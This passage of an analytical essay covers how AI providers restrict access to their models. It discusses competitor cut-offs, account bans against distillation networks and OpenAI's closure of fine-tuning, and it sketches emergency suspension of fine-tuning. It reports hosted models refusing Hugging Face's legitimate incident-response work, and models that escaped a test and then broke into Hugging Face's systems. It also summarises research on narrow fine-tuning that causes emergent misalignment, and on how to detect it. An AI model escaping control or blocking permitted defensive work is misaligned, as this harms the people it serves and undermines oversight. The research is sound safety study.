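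A rule like this works best against established companies that publish financial accounts and have lawyers who read the terms, and much less well against customers willing to lie about who they are.

### Competitors: Windsurf and Cursor

A provider may also stop supplying a company because a competitor has bought it or is about to. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly going to buy Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice. Users could still connect the tool to Claude with their own API keys. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and in July Cognition bought Windsurf and announced that Claude was available in the tool again.

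OpenAI gave far more notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, another popular programming tool. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. SpaceX already owned xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's.

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed shutting off Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November and described this as the maximum notice in the contract. That date is exactly 90 days after the purchase was completed, which suggests that OpenAI had 90 days to cancel after a change of owner. Cursor could choose to leave sooner, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

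OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, which makes the concern credible. But OpenAI also sells a programming tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI could have had both motives, and its announcement is not enough to tell whether it did.

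The planned closure had limited reach. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. He had an interest in making the loss seem small, and because Cursor is popular, 5 per cent may still represent many people. International Business Times reported that developers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

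Those routes do not fit well with OpenAI's stated reason. If OpenAI feared what SpaceX might do with its models' answers, the cut-off would not have fully addressed that concern, because many of those answers would still have appeared in a SpaceX product. But it would have ended a large direct contract and left developers who used their own keys accountable to OpenAI for what they did.

The decision affected new models sooner, because OpenAI said it would not provide Cursor with any. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later.

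The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI announced a temporary extension with no end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and added the GPT-6 family, including Astra.

The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. If those protections are substantial, OpenAI gained something by threatening to cut off access that it would not have gained by actually doing so. But the companies have not described the protections, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch,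 including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

Developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor never lost access, but for three months they didn't know whether they would. Some may have moved to another tool. OpenAI could have avoided much of this uncertainty by negotiating the protections first, although SpaceX would have had less reason to agree to them without a deadline.

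Commercial bans are unusually easy to reverse because business relationships can change, while a Chinese parent company's nationality seldom does. A takeover can collapse, as Windsurf's did, or two rivals can find that they need each other. Anthropic's models were available in Grok Build even though SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

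### Abusers: closing accounts for what they do

A provider can ban an account for misuse without knowing who owns it, but it must first recognise the misuse, which can take some time. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. After detecting the campaign, the company spent ten days working out its extent and closed accounts as it found them.

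Misuse is harder to recognise when each request looks innocent. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the accusation the same day, amid growing American concern about Chinese firms gaining an improper advantage.

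| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it was mainly after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically sensitive subjects |

The three figures add up to about 16.55 million exchanges, or roughly 690 per account. An account in Anthropic's lowest tier, which allows 50 requests a minute, could make that many in under 15 minutes. A single account in the fourth tier, at 4,000 a minute, could have made all 16.55 million in about three days if no other limit had applied. A cap on requests per account is therefore a poor defence. Anthropic says that spreading the work across accounts helped DeepSeek handle more requests, made its access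 more reliable and avoided detection.

Anthropic instead had to look for patterns across accounts. A single request for expert data analysis could come from anyone, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of accounts with coordinated timing, probably come from one organisation. This kind of detection can also flag legitimate users, since a university course may produce many similar requests from accounts that the same department pays for. Anthropic has not published how often it closes such accounts by mistake.

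Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with that company's public product plans. This is more specific than a general suspicion of Chinese traffic, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and used the post to argue for export controls on chips.

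The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek's total was far smaller than MiniMax's, but a well-chosen set of 150,000 answers could still be useful. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach several small models to reason.

### Why closing fraudulent accounts achieves little

Anthropic's region and ownership bans already covered all three companies. Anthropic says the companies evaded these bans by buying access from resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, some of them on outside cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

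Suppose an account works for 30 days before the provider closes it, and its operator takes one day to replace it. The operator then has a working account 97 per cent of the time. If the provider closes each account after one day instead, this falls to 50 per cent. The provider can get the same result with accounts that last 30 days by making them take 30 days to replace. Closing more accounts without closing them sooner or slowing their replacement mostly creates work for both sides.

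Anthropic built systems to recognise copying and coordinated accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies, which should help when a reseller moves from one platform to another. People setting up fraudulent accounts had most often exploited the programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so Anthropic tightened its checks on those accounts, which honest students and researchers now face too.

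How quickly Anthropic closed accounts mattered as much as how many it closed. It discovered MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so Anthropic had evidently not shut out the whole campaign by then, either because it could not or because it wanted to keep watching. Its post does not say when it closed the accounts, or whether it found and closed all 24,000.

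A user whose account is closed still keeps every answer they have saved. For an ordinary customer these are a by-product, but a company training a rival model uses the service to collect them. Anthropic can stop that company from collecting more answers, but it cannot remove what the rival model has already learned from them.

### The refusal of Hugging Face's investigators

Providers also refuse particular requests without closing the account, and this can affect people who are trying to prevent the harm the provider fears. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and moved through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend.

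Hugging Face needed to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, confirms that its investigators first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards, which Hugging Face wrote "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests.

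The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The model's developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), had invited OpenAI's Chinese customers to switch two years earlier.

Fortune (2026) observed that this choice of model attracted more attention than the break-in. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a later Hugging Face report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused. They had "refused a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it.

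The classifier Anthropic had added to Fable 5 two weeks earlier may have contributed to the refusals, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Opus refused as well. Fable 5's practice of passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 would have been little help to an investigator whose requests Opus also refused.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so the episode suited its interests. But it said explicitly that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers. Its account is also technically plausible, because an investigator studying an attack and a criminal preparing one may submit the same code, and a filter that checks only the text has little basis for treating them differently.

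When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it did not know which model had attacked it. It pointed out that no usage policy had bound the attacker, while the safeguards had obstructed the defence. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test. One was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Banning customers would not have stopped these models, because they were not customers.

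### Approved lists for security work

When a provider can't tell defenders from attackers by the text of a request, it can check who the sender is. It blocks the sensitive abilities by default and opens them only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has verified. Unlike an ordinary ban, this also keeps out anyone the provider hasn't noticed.

OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The version it released to the public in September 2026 refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities at first, although OpenAI planned to extend access with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had already split one model in a similar way, giving the public Fable 5 and its Glasswing partners Mythos 5.

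Suppose 1,000 defenders and ten attackers want help with the same kinds of code. A filter that refuses all of them blocks 1,000 defenders to stop ten attackers. If the provider instead verifies applicants and gives the unfiltered model to those who pass, it might approve 900 defenders and one attacker who fools it, leaving 100 defenders still blocked. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage that attacker could do, so a provider might accept verification for finding software bugs but reject it for something far more dangerous.

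Fraud is a serious threat to such a list, since people had exploited security research programmes, among others, to set up fraudulent accounts with Anthropic. Attackers may also break into an approved account, as in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenario. The provider can at least limit the damage by giving each approved organisation only the abilities it needs and continuing to monitor its use.

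The timing of approval matters to defenders too. In Forlini's timeline, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July, so an organisation that applied for access after discovering a break-in might not get it until the attack was over. Providers could approve hospitals, infrastructure companies and security teams in advance, but many organisations will not think to apply until they need access.

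Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident occurs. Running their own model avoids refusals and keeps stolen credentials and attack data inside the organisation, which a hosted model cannot do at any access tier. This advice is easier to follow for a company with its own data-centre hardware. In a comment under the disclosure, one reader asked what smaller organisations without such hardware should do. Another replied that four small desktop computers built for AI would be enough to run GLM-5.2 for this work.

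## OpenAI's closing of self-serve fine-tuning, 2026 to 2027

In May 2026 OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform, on which customers trained their own versions of its models without help from OpenAI staff. The closure removes one feature for all customers in stages, unlike a ban on a region or a competitor, which removes every model for some customers. OpenAI set separate rules for training new models and for using existing ones, so the case shows which parts of a fine-tuning service a provider can switch off separately.

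OpenAI opened the service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It wrote in a later announcement that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. Many of those models were probably experiments, since a customer may train several versions before choosing one.

### New training ends in three steps

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's public list of retirements, gives the schedule. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train either. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to create a new training job.

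The table sets these steps beside an earlier closure and the dates on which existing fine-tuned models stop working.

| Date | What OpenAI ends | For whom | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2024 | New training on babbage-002 and davinci-002 | Everyone | 60 days |
| 7 May 2026 | New training | Organisations that had never fine-tuned | None |
| 2 July 2026 | New training | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model for 60 days | 8 weeks |
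| 23 October 2026 | Use of models trained on six older bases | Everyone | 6 months |
| 6 January 2027 | New training | Everyone else | 8 months |
| 14 January 2027 | Use of models trained on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | Everyone | 3 months |

OpenAI told developers about the wind-down on 7 May, the day the first restriction began, so a company that had spent weeks preparing training examples but had not yet run a job got no warning. Inactive customers had eight weeks' notice. They could apparently have kept their access by making a single request to an old fine-tuned model after the announcement, because the 60-day activity window before 2 July had only begun on 3 May.

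OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether it checked activity only on 2 July or still checks it. If it still does, a firm that uses its model once a year, perhaps for tax returns, could lose the right to train after any two months without using the model.

The final date for new training jobs is slightly uncertain. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI still gave it as 6 January 2027, but on 1 December TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) gave it as 15 December 2026. Either OpenAI brought the date forward in between or TecAdmin made a mistake.

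### Existing models run until their base model goes

Customers who lose the right to train new models can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model. The link to the base model has a practical reason: an adapter cannot run without its base, and even if the provider stores a complete altered model, it has to maintain machines and software for an old design.

OpenAI had already ended some new training while keeping existing fine-tuned models available in 2024, on a smaller scale. That August it announced that it would stop new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002, two older text models, from 28 October. It told customers that the models they had already trained on these bases were not affected. Those models stayed on OpenAI's list for almost two more years, until their removal date in October 2026.

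An earlier closure was harsher. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its original fine-tuning interface the following January, along with every model customers had trained through it. Those customers could train replacements through the new interface, an option OpenAI's customers will not have in 2027.

OpenAI's promise to run fine-tuned models until the base model is "deprecated" is less clear than it looks. OpenAI defines a model as deprecated when it announces the model's retirement, not when the model stops working. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out the contradiction. Read literally, the promise had already expired for models trained on GPT-4.1 nano, because OpenAI had announced that model's retirement on 22 April, two weeks before it made the promise. In practice, those models could be used until October. By November,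 OpenAI had added a clearer statement that fine-tuned versions follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models.

Digital Matters also warned readers about an old assurance, still on the same page, that fine-tuned models were "not affected". It came from notices from 2023 and 2024, but a customer searching the page for "fine-tuned" could easily have thought it was current.

### Did the October removal happen?

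OpenAI listed the fine-tuned versions of six models for removal on 23 October 2026: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Fine-tuned versions can remain available after their base model is shut down. OpenAI set the shutdown of the base versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 for 28 September, 25 days before the removal date for their fine-tuned versions.

The wider shutdown went ahead on 23 October. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had taken versions of GPT-4 and o1 offline, and TecAdmin confirms that o4-mini was also shut down on 23 October. OpenAI's November list of upcoming retirements no longer included any of the October models.

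Neither Batista nor TecAdmin mentions what happened to the six fine-tuned versions due to be shut down that day. OpenAI very probably removed them, since it had given them their own entries and a date. But a few may have kept running, because a developer in the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated* recorded that some fine-tuned versions had done so after an earlier official shutdown.

OpenAI recommended ordinary models as replacements. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, it suggested GPT-5.4 nano, a newer small model. On 1 October, three weeks before the removal, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 nano would also shut down, on 1 April 2027. A customer who switched to it on the last day would have to switch again within a little over five months.

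### Eight days for the last models

Until mid-October, a customer could reasonably have planned to fine-tune once more on a base model that OpenAI was keeping available. On 7 October, Digital Matters treated the period up to 6 January as a last chance to do this. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and the fine-tuned versions of all four on 14 January 2027.

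If OpenAI keeps to both dates, a customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on 6 January can use it for eight days. Training costs money and a business also has to test the result, so the right to train has lost most of its value before it formally ends. OpenAI could have spared customers this problem by announcing both dates in May.

The January retirement covers all the main base models that could still be fine-tuned after October. Unless OpenAI extends access for particular customers, few or no models fine-tuned on the self-serve platform will still be running after 14 January. Most customers will be able to use their models for only about a week after training ends, although in principle use can outlast training by years, as it did with babbage-002.

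### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI told developers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers needed it, and did not present the closure as a safety measure. Its email, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats", so customers could now get the results they wanted more cheaply and quickly by writing better prompts.

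OpenAI gave different reasons for retiring the older base models. Its April email, copied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, mentioned reliability and making it simpler to choose a model. OpenAI also writes that it retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but that is a general introduction to all its retirements.

The schedule would also have been strange for a safety measure, because someone already using the service to train harmful models could have continued for eight months, while a hospital that had never used it could no longer start from the first day.

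OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Many companies fine-tuned models to make them answer in a fixed format or tone, and newer models often do this when asked. Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives, both for the companies that sell it and for those that use it. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI, thinks that a small group of specialised companies are training models more than ever, while most engineers no longer want to.

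As recently as 2025, though, OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to businesses, comparing it to having a suit tailored. Its email included no figures for the fall in demand. OpenAI may also have wanted to save money, as one customer guessed in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Keeping old base models running for a shrinking number of fine-tuned versions ties up machines that OpenAI could use for newer models. A wish to save money would fit the timing, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

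### What customers lose

In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with models trained on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing spent on them would be wasted. Another replied that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet and would probably get six months' notice, but OpenAI later gave it three months' notice.

The customer can't recover the cost of training or move the fine-tuned model to another provider. They also lose the time they spent checking that the model behaved well, since they must test any replacement from scratch.

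Customers also complained about how few models they could fine-tune. One user said that ordinary fine-tuning on examples was available only for the GPT-4.1 models, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, only for o4-mini. According to Sawers, OpenAI confirmed that it would not add new models during the wind-down. The customers most affected had to compare their old fine-tuned model with a newer one they could not fine-tune.

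Better prompts will not help all fine-tuning customers. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters wrote that instructions and retrieval, which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt, did not produce a consistent personality. Another customer worried about accuracy in a specialised profession. These complaints show that OpenAI's explanation doesn't fit everyone, but they are few and come from people with a reason to post, so they are weak evidence of how many customers it does fit.

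### Notice periods and the exception for safety

OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods for retiring a model:

- Generally available models get at least six months.
- Specialised variants, such as those for programming or research, get at least three months. By November 2026 OpenAI had added image generators to this group.
- Preview models can go with much less notice, such as two weeks, and OpenAI advises businesses not to depend on them.

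These periods apply to retiring models, not to ending a feature, so OpenAI could, on the day it told new organisations, stop them from training.

The January retirement is harder to reconcile with the policy. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were generally available models, yet OpenAI gave three months' notice, and its list includes no explanation. It gave the full six months for GPT-5 and o3. By 30 October a customer had started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum complaining that the January shutdown came "without required notice". The complaint looks justified under the published minimum.

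The policy has an exception that lets OpenAI move faster if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. It does not define these concerns or set a shorter minimum notice period, so OpenAI could retire a model the same day. In August 2026 the policy also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but OpenAI had removed that sentence by November. OpenAI has not said that it used the exception for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

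An exception this broad is reasonable for a real emergency, when even two weeks might be too long. To keep people from training a model to ignore its safeguards, OpenAI could use the same switches in an emergency as in this closure, but without the months of notice. It would have to decide whether to stop only new training or also shut off the models that customers had already trained.

OpenAI can also make exceptions in a customer's favour. It invites developers to ask its sales team about paying for dedicated machines that keep a model available after its shutdown date. This option is probably most useful to large businesses. OpenAI does not say whether it covers fine-tuned versions.

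### Where customers can still fine-tune

Microsoft kept fine-tuning open for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its cloud platform, Foundry. Early in 2026 it advertised that from April it would be the only provider offering this, and that hundreds of customers were already using fine-tuned versions of the two models on Foundry. It promised to keep offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and to let customers run the resulting models until 31 March 2027.

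That is eleven weeks longer than OpenAI allows, but only customers who had started fine-tuning these models in Foundry by 31 March 2026 qualify. OpenAI announced its wind-down five weeks after that date, so developers who learned of the closure from its email were too late to qualify. Those already using both companies could continue at Microsoft for a while.

Sawers reported in May that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Like OpenAI's, these fine-tuned models would depend on a provider that can retire the base model.

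Open-weight models avoid that problem. A customer can train an adapter with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the base model first, and keep both the adapter and the base model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, so customers can still fine-tune an OpenAI model. They have to supply their own computing power and expertise, which the self-serve platform did not require.

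## What an emergency suspension of closed fine-tuning would stop

OpenAI gave its active fine-tuning customers eight months before ending their right to train new models. In an emergency, a provider would want to act within hours and would first have to decide which parts of the service to stop. The provider can disable even a finished model because customers never receive the weights.

### From upload to use

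A fine-tuning job starts when the customer uploads training examples. The provider may screen them for forbidden content before training the model. During training it may save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The provider or the customer then evaluates the result, one of them deploys it by connecting it to the API, and the customer's software begins to use it. Services differ in the order and number of these steps, but a provider could suspend any of them.

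| Stage | What a suspension stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Data upload | New training examples | Jobs that use examples already uploaded |
| Screening | Approval of new jobs | Jobs already approved, and all finished models |
| Training | Running jobs | Finished models, and checkpoints that customers can use |
| Saved checkpoints | Use of unfinished models, and restarts of cancelled jobs | Finished models |
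| Evaluation | Release of newly trained models | Models already in service |
| Deployment | Connection of more models to the API | Models already in service |
| Use | Answers from fine-tuned models | The base model |

Blocking uploads does little on its own, because customers can start new jobs with training examples already stored on the provider's machines. Refusing to approve any new job prevents this without affecting customers whose models are finished.

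Cancelling running jobs is harsher, since customers lose training time they may have paid for, and it may come too late to stop a customer getting a harmful skill. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained language models to write insecure code and tested checkpoints during training. Training took about 40 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the skill by step 8. If a service lets customers use checkpoints, someone who wants a harmful skill could have most of it a fifth of the way through the job. A provider that cancels jobs therefore also needs to block access to the checkpoints those jobs have saved.

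Holding models back at evaluation or deployment is less disruptive because training continues. If the provider later decides that a model is safe, the customer has lost only time. This suits a provider that isn't yet sure whether it has an emergency.

Only a suspension of use affects models already answering requests. The provider can refuse requests to the fine-tuned models, keep their files and restore them one at a time. Customers could take their training examples to another service, perhaps one that offers the same base model, as Microsoft's did with GPT-4o.

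### Thirty days without new jobs

Suppose a provider has 10,000 fine-tuned models in service, 200 jobs running and 300 new jobs a day, and that 1 per cent of each are harmful. These numbers are invented to illustrate what each measure would do.

If the provider accepts no new jobs for thirty days, it turns away 9,000, of which 90 would have produced harmful models. The 100 harmful models already in service, more than the suspension prevents, stay in use. If the provider lets the running jobs finish, those jobs will produce two more, for a total of 102.

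A stop on new jobs looks less effective when time is taken into account. Over the thirty days, the 100 existing models are available for a total of 3,000 model-days. The 90 new models would have arrived at three a day and been available for an average of about 15 days each, or about 1,350 model-days in total. The stop therefore prevents only about 31 per cent of the harmful use that would have been possible that month.

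The suspension may also only postpone the 90 jobs. If the provider reopens the service unchanged, the same customers can submit them on the thirty-first day. The suspension has a lasting effect only if the provider uses the time to fix something, such as its screening.

Disabling all fine-tuned models would immediately stop the 100 harmful ones, but it would also disable 9,900 harmless ones. That is 99 harmless models for each harmful one, the same ratio as among the jobs that the provider turned away. Disabling a model can harm a customer more than delaying a job, because a company whose job has to wait can usually keep doing what it did before, while a company whose model is disabled may have a product that no longer works. If the model sorts messages from patients, disabling it could also be dangerous.

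The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent. If only one model in 10,000 were harmful, disabling all 10,000 would switch off 9,999 harmless models to stop one harmful one, and turning away 9,000 jobs would prevent, on average, less than one harmful model. The harmful share of new jobs could also rise suddenly, for example if criminals learned of a gap in the screening. At 5 per cent, the same thirty-day suspension would prevent 450 harmful models, 4.5 times the number already in service.

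### How a narrow set of examples can change a whole model

A customer can produce a harmful model without meaning to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a programming task and received code with security holes. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

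The researchers measured misalignment by having a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, or roughly how harmless it was, and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 that the researchers had registered in advance.

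The lower figure is the better guide, because the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting results. Even 6 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would get such answers, because many of the questions invite them, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world.

The experiment included two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the code was requested for a security course. The apparent purpose of the examples therefore mattered as well as their content. This is a problem for a provider that screens uploads, because a filter that looks only at the code could not distinguish the harmful set from the nearly harmless one.

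OpenAI researchers soon found the effect in other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the upload would be less likely to notice them.

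Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, also produced the effect. A provider that suspended only training on examples would leave reinforcement learning available as a way to produce it.

Later findings differ on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-weight model on the original data and found few misaligned answers, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the version framed as teaching material. That version, the control that worked for GPT-4o, did not reduce misaligned answers in the smaller model and may have increased them.

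Other training data gave higher rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, with 168 prompts outside those subjects, and found rates between 27 and 35 per cent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports 17 to 35 per cent across several models and subjects, and almost none after fine-tuning on aligned examples. Insecure code may be a weak trigger, since Wang and colleagues also found it had less effect than bad advice.

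The base model's earlier training does not seem to prevent fine-tuning from making it misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested, including one whose earlier training had made it unusually well behaved, became misaligned after each of three kinds of fine-tuning.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found the result highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and suggests that researchers may partly be measuring such artefacts. This is a stronger reason to distrust precise rates than to doubt that the effect exists. Domingues and colleagues add that the rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, paired 12 of those datasets with harmless answers to the same prompts, and found hardly any of the effect in models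 trained on the harmless versions.

Nearly all these experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. Most businesses upload examples of good work, so accidental misalignment is probably uncommon. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company that trains a model on old customer emails containing some bad advice might still be at risk, because the effect depended on the proportion of wrong answers in the training data.

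Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, making it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Finding the hundred

If customers can produce harmful models without meaning to, the provider cannot find those models by investigating customers alone. It also has to test the models, which it can do because it holds all of them.

The test that Schreiber and Goldstein used has 240 prompts and collects three answers to each, so checking 10,000 models would take 7.2 million short answers. A large provider could produce these in a few days or less. Suppose 100 of the models are harmful, and the test catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The provider would disable 90 of the 100 harmful models and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. That is far better for customers than losing all 10,000, and staff could review the 585 flagged models by hand.

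A provider can also examine a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues compared this activity in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", that was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Among the models they examined, the change in activity on a single prompt could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. A check that takes so little compute could run on every model before deployment. It is still unproven on real customers' varied models, most of which were presumably not trained on bad advice.

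Neither method would reliably find a model trained for one harmful purpose. A model that writes convincing fraudulent invoices might answer every general question politely. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and found that misaligned models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in their rates of each kind. A provider that used one overall score would miss some misaligned models.

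Whether to disable the models before testing them depends on the danger. If they might help someone make a weapon, the provider could disable them all, test them and restore those that pass. If they might only give rude or misleading answers, it makes more sense to leave them running during testing and disable those that fail.

It may be possible to repair a misaligned model instead of withdrawing it. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then removed the resulting misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* found similarly rapid recovery but traced much of it to differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned again in repeated cycles. A provider should therefore retest a repaired model before restoring it. It should also exempt repairs from any suspension of training, which would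 otherwise block them.

Changing the training settings might prevent many cases of accidental misalignment without any suspension. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of its task. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. They could not use GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they instead cut the size of each training adjustment to 3 per cent of its former value, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all the skill. A provider could impose such limits on all jobs overnight. The limits would not stop a customer who wants the harmful skill itself, because the model still learns it.

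### Four emergencies

A provider that knows which customer is training a harmful model doesn't need a general suspension. It can cancel the job, lock the checkpoints, disable the customer's other models and close the account without affecting anyone else. A stop on all new jobs makes more sense when the provider knows that somebody is training such models but not who. It might find their output online and be unable to trace it, or the customer might keep returning under new names, as the networks that copied Claude's answers did. Even then, the stop doesn't affect models the customer has already finished.

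Suspending new fine-tuning jobs is best suited to an emergency caused by a flaw in the service's screening. Until the provider repairs the filter, it cannot tell good uploads from bad ones, so every job it accepts is a risk. The suspension can end once the filter is repaired.

The provider also has to deal with the models it trained while the flaw existed. In the invented example, a flaw unnoticed for 20 days would have affected up to 6,000 jobs. The provider could take those models out of service and leave the older ones running. If it has kept the training examples, it can run them through the repaired filter, which is quicker than testing each model. But the work on emergent misalignment suggests that even a working filter would pass some harmful training sets, such as those containing subtly wrong advice, so testing a sample of the models would also be sensible.

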